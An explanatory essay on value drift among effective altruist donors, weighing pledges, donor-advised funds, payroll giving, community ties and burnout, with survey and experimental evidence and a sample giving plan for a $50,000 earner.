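Suppose Hannah earns £40,000 and gives £4,000 a year. She has a child, nursery costs her £3,000 a year, and she cuts her giving to £1,000. She hasn't learned anything new about charities, so on Meissner's wording she seems to fail. But if she always expected to have children and to give less while they were small, she could have put this on the list. Savoie similarly doesn't count couples as having drifted if they planned to have children and then changed their lives in the expected ways.

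The third question is the most useful for Hannah. Nursery fees explain the whole cut, but only while she is paying them. If she is still giving £1,000 when the child is ten, and nothing else has made money tight, the original reason no longer applies. A 43-year-old commenter on Meissner's post thought many people's involvement would fall and rise again. The commenter said that if they had joined in college, their thirties would have looked like value drift and their forties like a recovery. Meissner replied that most of the people he had talked to who were politically engaged when young had started families, bought houses and never become engaged again. Hannah would do well to write down a date for reconsidering the cut.

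Daniel gives 10% too, and stops after reading a philosophical objection. He seems to pass easily, since he is better informed about moral philosophy. But what he should do next depends on what the objection persuaded him of. If he now believes that he owes more to his fellow citizens than to foreigners, he has a reason to give the same money to a cause at home. If he now believes that giving is optional, he may keep the money without doing wrong, but he could still want to help, and an argument about duty doesn't explain why he no longer does. It would also help to know whether he read any replies, and whether he went looking for the objection after seeing the price of a new kitchen. Larks would suspect that he stopped because he wanted the kitchen. Daniel may still be right, and if his reasons hold up, he should be free to stop.

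A serious weakness of the test is that the earlier self writes the list. A zealous 20-year-old might accept only new evidence about which charities work best, and so rule out learning that her morality was too demanding. A more relaxed one might accept "becoming wiser", which would excuse almost anything. Meissner's own example favours lessons from moral philosophy over lessons from life, which is unsurprising in a movement where many people enjoy moral philosophy. If Hannah learned something from caring for her child that she couldn't have understood beforehand, the second question gives the wrong answer. The underlying difficulty affects both the person who writes the list and the person who reads it. As Jurczyk notes, people's values are what they consider important, so their own values tend to look good to them.

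A partial check on the list is to ask whether it would have rejected the way its author came to effective altruism. If so, it is probably too strict. Beck's argument is also a reason for the older self to treat the list as advice from someone who knew her well and had not yet got used to spending the money. *Treat future you like a different person* similarly recommends trying to motivate one's future self, knowing that by default she might not share one's values. The older self can overrule the list, but she should be able to say what she has learned since writing it.

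## Choosing safeguards: pledges, locked funds, community and habits

Meissner's 2018 post lists more than a dozen ways people can guard against changes they don't want. He called these suggestions very tentative and based them largely on his intuition. He warned that some would do nothing for many people and some could be harmful.

His recommendations work in four ways. Some remove a later choice, as when a donor puts money into a donor-advised fund. Pledges and public statements make it costlier to quit. Other recommendations concern the company a person keeps, and the rest are meant to keep the original motive alive. The devices that remove a choice or raise the cost of quitting differ a lot in how much they hold in place:

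| Device | What it binds | What it leaves free | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised fund | Money already paid in | Which charities get it, and when | The donor can't get the money back in an emergency |
| Payroll giving | Each month's gift, until the donor cancels | Cancelling, or switching charity | Less cash every month |
| Specialised career capital | The range of tempting jobs available later | How much to give, and how hard to work | The skills lose value if the field turns out to matter less |
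| 10% Pledge | A tenth of future income, by conscience only | The choice of charity and career, and resigning | Less room for low-paid work, children or illness |
| Public commitment | The person's reputation with those who heard it | Everything else | Embarrassment, and a temptation to hide doubts |

### Removing a later choice

The donor-advised fund is the only device in the table that a donor cannot undo. If Tom, who bought the larger house, had paid $20,000 into a fund the year before, he could not have spent that money on the house, but he could still have advised the fund to send it to a guide dog charity. A fund therefore protects money well against a loss of altruism but badly against a loss of effectiveness. When Whitfield estimated how much of pledgers' giving reached highly effective charities, he left out gifts to donor-advised funds because he couldn't tell whether the charities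 that eventually received the money would be effective.

Giving directly to a charity commits the money and settles where it goes, so a fund mainly suits someone with a good reason to wait, such as wanting another year to compare charities. Jurczyk suggests that people prone to drift use a fund or recurring donations. People less prone to drift can invest the money and give later, or save it until someone offers to match their donation.

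Savoie recommended payroll giving, in which an employer sends part of a salary to charity before the employee receives it. Employees can still cancel, but they keep giving if they do nothing. This would have helped Alice, the composite character in Savoie's story who drifted, but it would have done little for Priya, who stopped caring and would have cancelled.

Savoie was also wary of spending years on broad skills that keep attractive non-altruistic careers open. Someone who trains in malaria epidemiology has fewer such temptations than a management consultant. But the field may turn out to matter less than it seemed to at 23, and by then retraining is expensive. One reader of Meissner's post, who had left a charity job to become a nurse practitioner, had long worried about investing heavily in a problem that might later stop being a high priority. It makes sense to lock in money more readily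 than a career, because a badly chosen specialism can waste a decade rather than a single donation.

### Making it costlier to quit

Giving What We Can describes its pledge as a form of pre-commitment, an idea it credits to the economist Thomas Schelling. It also gives the example of paying for a year at the gym so that not going feels wasteful. Unlike a fund, the pledge covers income that the pledger hasn't earned yet, but it isn't legally binding.

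The same is true of much larger promises. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026. A month earlier, those shares were worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). According to the company's filing, the pledge is voluntary and revocable. When donors who have pledged a percentage of their wealth get richer, the promised gift grows, but so does the amount they would keep by backing out. Many of Anthropic's employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so those who would like to lock in a gift now have to rely on still wanting to make it then.

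Michael Dickens, who had pledged 20% of his income, thought most people should take the 10% Pledge but that dedicated donors might be better off without it. His first objection was the loss of flexibility. Many people pledge at university, when it is hard to foresee children, medical bills or a very low-paid charity job. Dickens's own pledge made it harder for him to switch to a low-paid job. He believed that he would have given about as much without the pledge, and that it had therefore limited him without any benefit.

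His second objection was that obligation can crowd out the original motive, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. He noticed this in his planning for 2017. After pledging, he thought of the $25,000 he owed as one of three large expenses, alongside saving for retirement and exercising his stock options. He couldn't afford all three that year, and keeping his word seemed the least important, so he considered giving less. Then he remembered that he had originally wanted to give because it would help the world.

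The objection about flexibility is much weaker at 10% than at 20%. A pledger who moves from a $50,000 job to a $35,000 one owes $3,500 instead of $5,000, and someone whose circumstances become very difficult can resign. A commenter on Dickens's post suggested a norm against firm pledges of more than 10%, which seems sensible. One pledger saw the promise as a reminder for years when he might be too lazy to choose a charity or forget to give. He didn't think it could force him to act against his better judgement.

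The crowding-out objection is harder to answer because it depends on the person. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who had pledged at 21 described the opposite experience. After thinking about Parfit's Russian, the employee decided that it would be unfair to bind a future self who disagreed, but pledged anyway, expecting the pledge to help create a future self who agreed. Six years later, the employee had no regrets and thought the pledge had made a career spent helping others more likely. The employee therefore avoided the Russian's conflict with his older self, but the lack of regret doesn't show that the pledge was wise, since people who join a cult at 21 may also be glad of it six years later.

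Breaking a pledge can also mislead other people because, as one commenter pointed out, Giving What We Can and its funders use the number of pledgers to decide whether promoting the pledge is worthwhile. He concluded that people should make serious pledges only if they are confident they will keep them or if the promise itself enables something very valuable. That is a good reason for a student with no income to wait, or to start with a Trial Pledge.

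### Whether pledging changes what people give

Giving What We Can estimates that it caused about 33% of the donations its pledgers make. In its main survey on this, Whitfield asked pledgers what fraction of their gifts to high-impact charities they would still have made if they had never encountered the organisation. He converted each answer into the share of giving the organisation had caused, so "roughly half as much" counted as half. The 244 usable answers implied a share of 55%. He then assumed that the organisation had influenced people who didn't reply only half as much, which lowered the estimate to 40%. Combining several surveys gave 37% for ordinary pledgers and 14% for the largest donors, or 33% overall.

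These answers are people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done, given in a survey by the organisation in question. Whitfield acknowledges that he had no strong reason for choosing a discount of exactly half. The question also covers more than drift, since it counts as influenced both people who would have given the same amount to a less effective charity and people who would never have thought of giving. For a donor who is already committed, a pledge's effect on staying committed is probably smaller than 33%.

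Experiments can show cause and effect, though so far only on a much smaller scale. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *The Pledging Puzzle*, asked 512 people in a university laboratory to give $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash to poor households in Africa. One group could give immediately or refuse. A second could agree to give a week later or refuse, knowing that the experimenters would ask again before taking the money. A third could give immediately, promise to give later, or refuse. All but about 8% of participants came back a week later.

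When people could only give immediately, 31% did. When they could only promise to give, 66% promised, but almost half of them backed out, so 35% gave in the end. In the group with all three options, 35% also gave in the end, but 71% of those who promised backed out, presumably because the more willing donors had already given. The difference between 31% and 35% could easily be chance.

The researchers also sent some of the people who promised a thank-you email within hours. In the group with all three options, the emails cut the rate of backing out from 71% to 48% and raised the share who gave to about 46%. The people they thanked also reported feeling more pressure to donate.

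A private promise about $5 that everyone knows is provisional is very different from a public promise about a lifetime's income. Still, the results suggest that a promise does little by itself and that it matters to stay in touch with people between the promise and the payment. Giving What We Can (2026) is now prioritising pledge fulfilment, partly by improving how it welcomes new pledgers and by contacting those who don't record donations. The experiment also gives people who could afford to donate now a reason to distrust their own promises to donate later.

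Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports much higher retention among people who took a Trial Pledge before their 10% Pledge than among 10% pledgers on average. The organisation therefore more than doubled its estimate of a Trial Pledge's value, to $5,000. The trial may teach people to give regularly, but it may also just filter out those who dislike doing so. In the previous evaluation, only about one Trial Pledge in ten led to a 10% Pledge.

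Filtering alone could produce a large gap. Suppose 50 out of 100 people would keep a lifelong pledge. If all 100 took the 10% Pledge immediately, 50% would keep it. If they all took a Trial Pledge first, and only eight of those 50 and two of the others went on to the 10% Pledge, 80% of those ten would keep it, even though the trial hadn't changed anyone. For someone deciding whether to pledge, a trial is a good idea even if it only filters people, because it is much better to find out that one dislikes giving 10% after a year than after making a lifelong promise.

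### Friends, cities and employers

Meissner advises spending time with people who share one's values, and perhaps choosing a city or employer with this in mind. He recommends choosing the partner who makes one happiest, with some extra weight on shared values.

Jurczyk's interviews with 18 effective altruists give this advice some support. Fifteen said that losing their connection to the community could make them or others leave, whether by moving away, losing a job at an effective altruist organisation or falling out with people. Twelve mentioned competing values such as family or comfort. Only three said they had drifted themselves, and none of them had left. One blamed conflict with other members, another blamed burnout, and the third blamed both burnout and a move away from a city with an active group.

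The sample leans heavily towards committed people. About 61% had taken the pledge, compared with 36% of respondents to the 2018 EA Survey, and more than half had careers connected to effective altruism. Jurczyk asked interviewees to refer people who had withdrawn or left, but only two agreed to talk, and both were still substantially involved. The interviews are better evidence of what committed members fear than of why people leave.

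They also can't show whether friends keep people committed or committed people make more of these friends. Stories of one person changing with their surroundings help a little, because they compare the same person in different company. The interviewee who moved said that "different parts of me took over" among different people. After returning and hearing what others were working on, this person felt they were doing nothing good with their life and became involved again.

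The nurse practitioner told a similar story. Colleagues at the charity had thought it normal to earn and spend less, but classmates at graduate school mostly wanted a comfortable life, and the nurse began avoiding certain topics and thinking about spending more on clothes and appearance. Both accounts suggest that the people around someone affect their commitment, although either person's commitment might have been weakening anyway. The nurse's former colleagues weren't effective altruists, so friends who care about helping others in some other way may provide much of the same support.

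Relying only on other effective altruists to prevent drift is risky. Jurczyk thinks that spending time exclusively with them for this purpose seems close to cult-like, and she suspects that groupthink is a bigger risk for highly involved members than drifting through contact with outsiders. Seven of her interviewees mentioned conflict with the community as a reason for leaving, and a person whose job, flat and friends all depend on the same group could lose all of them in one quarrel.

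Peer pressure makes this worse. Meissner recommends public commitment partly because it makes people afraid of losing status if they later drift, yet he also asks others not to shame those who do. These are hard to combine, because a public commitment loses much of its force if nobody thinks less of people who leave, and if people do, anyone who is struggling has a reason to keep quiet. Jurczyk suspects that stigma helps to explain why people who had drifted didn't volunteer for her study. One interviewee sometimes felt that their reasons for working on animal welfare "have little to do with animals anymore" and were mostly social pressure. That person was still working, but pressure had replaced the original motive, much as the pledge briefly did for Dickens. A few friends who would notice someone's absence and be kind about it probably help more than a large audience.

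### Keeping the motive alive

Burnout played a part in two of the three cases of drift in the interviews, but none of the 18 people named it as a reason they might leave. Some thought the movement worried about it too much. One interviewee, who had given 10% for ten years, explained how exhaustion can change values. A person facing an impossible standard must either feel like a failure or decide that the standard doesn't matter, and many will prefer the second.

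To guard against value drift, Meissner recommends protecting sleep and exercise, finding ways to enjoy giving, and doing some of it with others. He also suggests that people return to whatever first moved them, but warns that distressing material such as slaughterhouse footage can traumatise some people. Small acts like a modest yearly donation may help people keep seeing themselves as altruistic. Someone told Meissner that such acts could use up willpower needed for more important work, but he noted that psychologists dispute this effect.

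He also recommends checking once or twice a year whether one's life still matches one's goals. This helps a person notice gradual changes like Alice's before several years pass, though it doesn't restore motivation by itself.

### A plan for a donor earning $50,000

Leah is 27, earns $50,000 before tax at a company with no link to effective altruism, and gives 10%, or $5,000 a year. She met most of the people she knows in the movement through a local group.

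**What to automate.** She sets up payroll giving of 9% of her salary, which sends $375 a month to a charity she has already chosen. She gives the last 1%, or $500, by hand each December, so that she has to think about which charities are best and why she gives. Setting a percentage is better than a fixed amount. If her salary rises to $60,000 and she still gives $5,000, she will be giving only 8.3% without having decided to cut back.

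She keeps an emergency reserve outside any fund and fixes its size in advance, because saving "a bit more first" was one of Alice's reasons for not giving. If she receives a bonus and wants time to decide where to donate part of it, she puts that part into a donor-advised fund and writes down a default charity and a deadline. She takes a one-year Trial Pledge at 10%, and considers the 10% Pledge only if the year went well and she could still manage 10% on a lower salary. She doesn't specialise her career just to restrain herself.

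She has a monthly meal with two friends who also give, and stays close to at least one person outside the movement who will tell her when people in it are being silly. If she moves to a new city, she contacts a group there before she leaves. She talks to a serious partner about her giving before they combine their finances.

Every January she spends an hour reviewing what percentage she gave, where it went, whether she is well, whom she has seen, and whether she still wants to do this. She checks any cut in her giving against her list of acceptable reasons.

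After five years at this salary she will have given $25,000, which she can't take back if she later changes her mind. The plan doesn't guarantee the sixth year's $5,000, so she also watches for warning signs. The thresholds for these signs are arbitrary, but choosing them in advance makes the signs harder to explain away.

| Sign | What it may mean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| She gave less than 8% last year, for no reason on her list | Lifestyle drift | Restore the payroll gift that week |
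| She paused her giving "for now" with no restart date | The start of a longer lapse | Set a date and tell a friend |
| She hasn't talked to anyone else who gives in six months | A lost connection | Arrange a meal or a call |
| She gives every month and resents it | Burnout, or obligation replacing the motive | Rest, and give less for a fixed period if that helps |
| She hides her doubts from her friends in the group | Social pressure | Talk to someone outside it |
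| She has found an argument against giving that she can't answer | A real change of mind | Read the best replies, wait a month, then decide |

A missed payment is a reason to make giving more automatic, but resentment is a reason to ease the commitment. If Leah is exhausted, a bigger or more public pledge would add to the pressure that is wearing her out. Giving 5% for a year and then returning to 10% would reduce her donations by $2,500. Stopping for good at 28 would reduce them by $5,000 a year for the rest of her career, even if she never got a raise.
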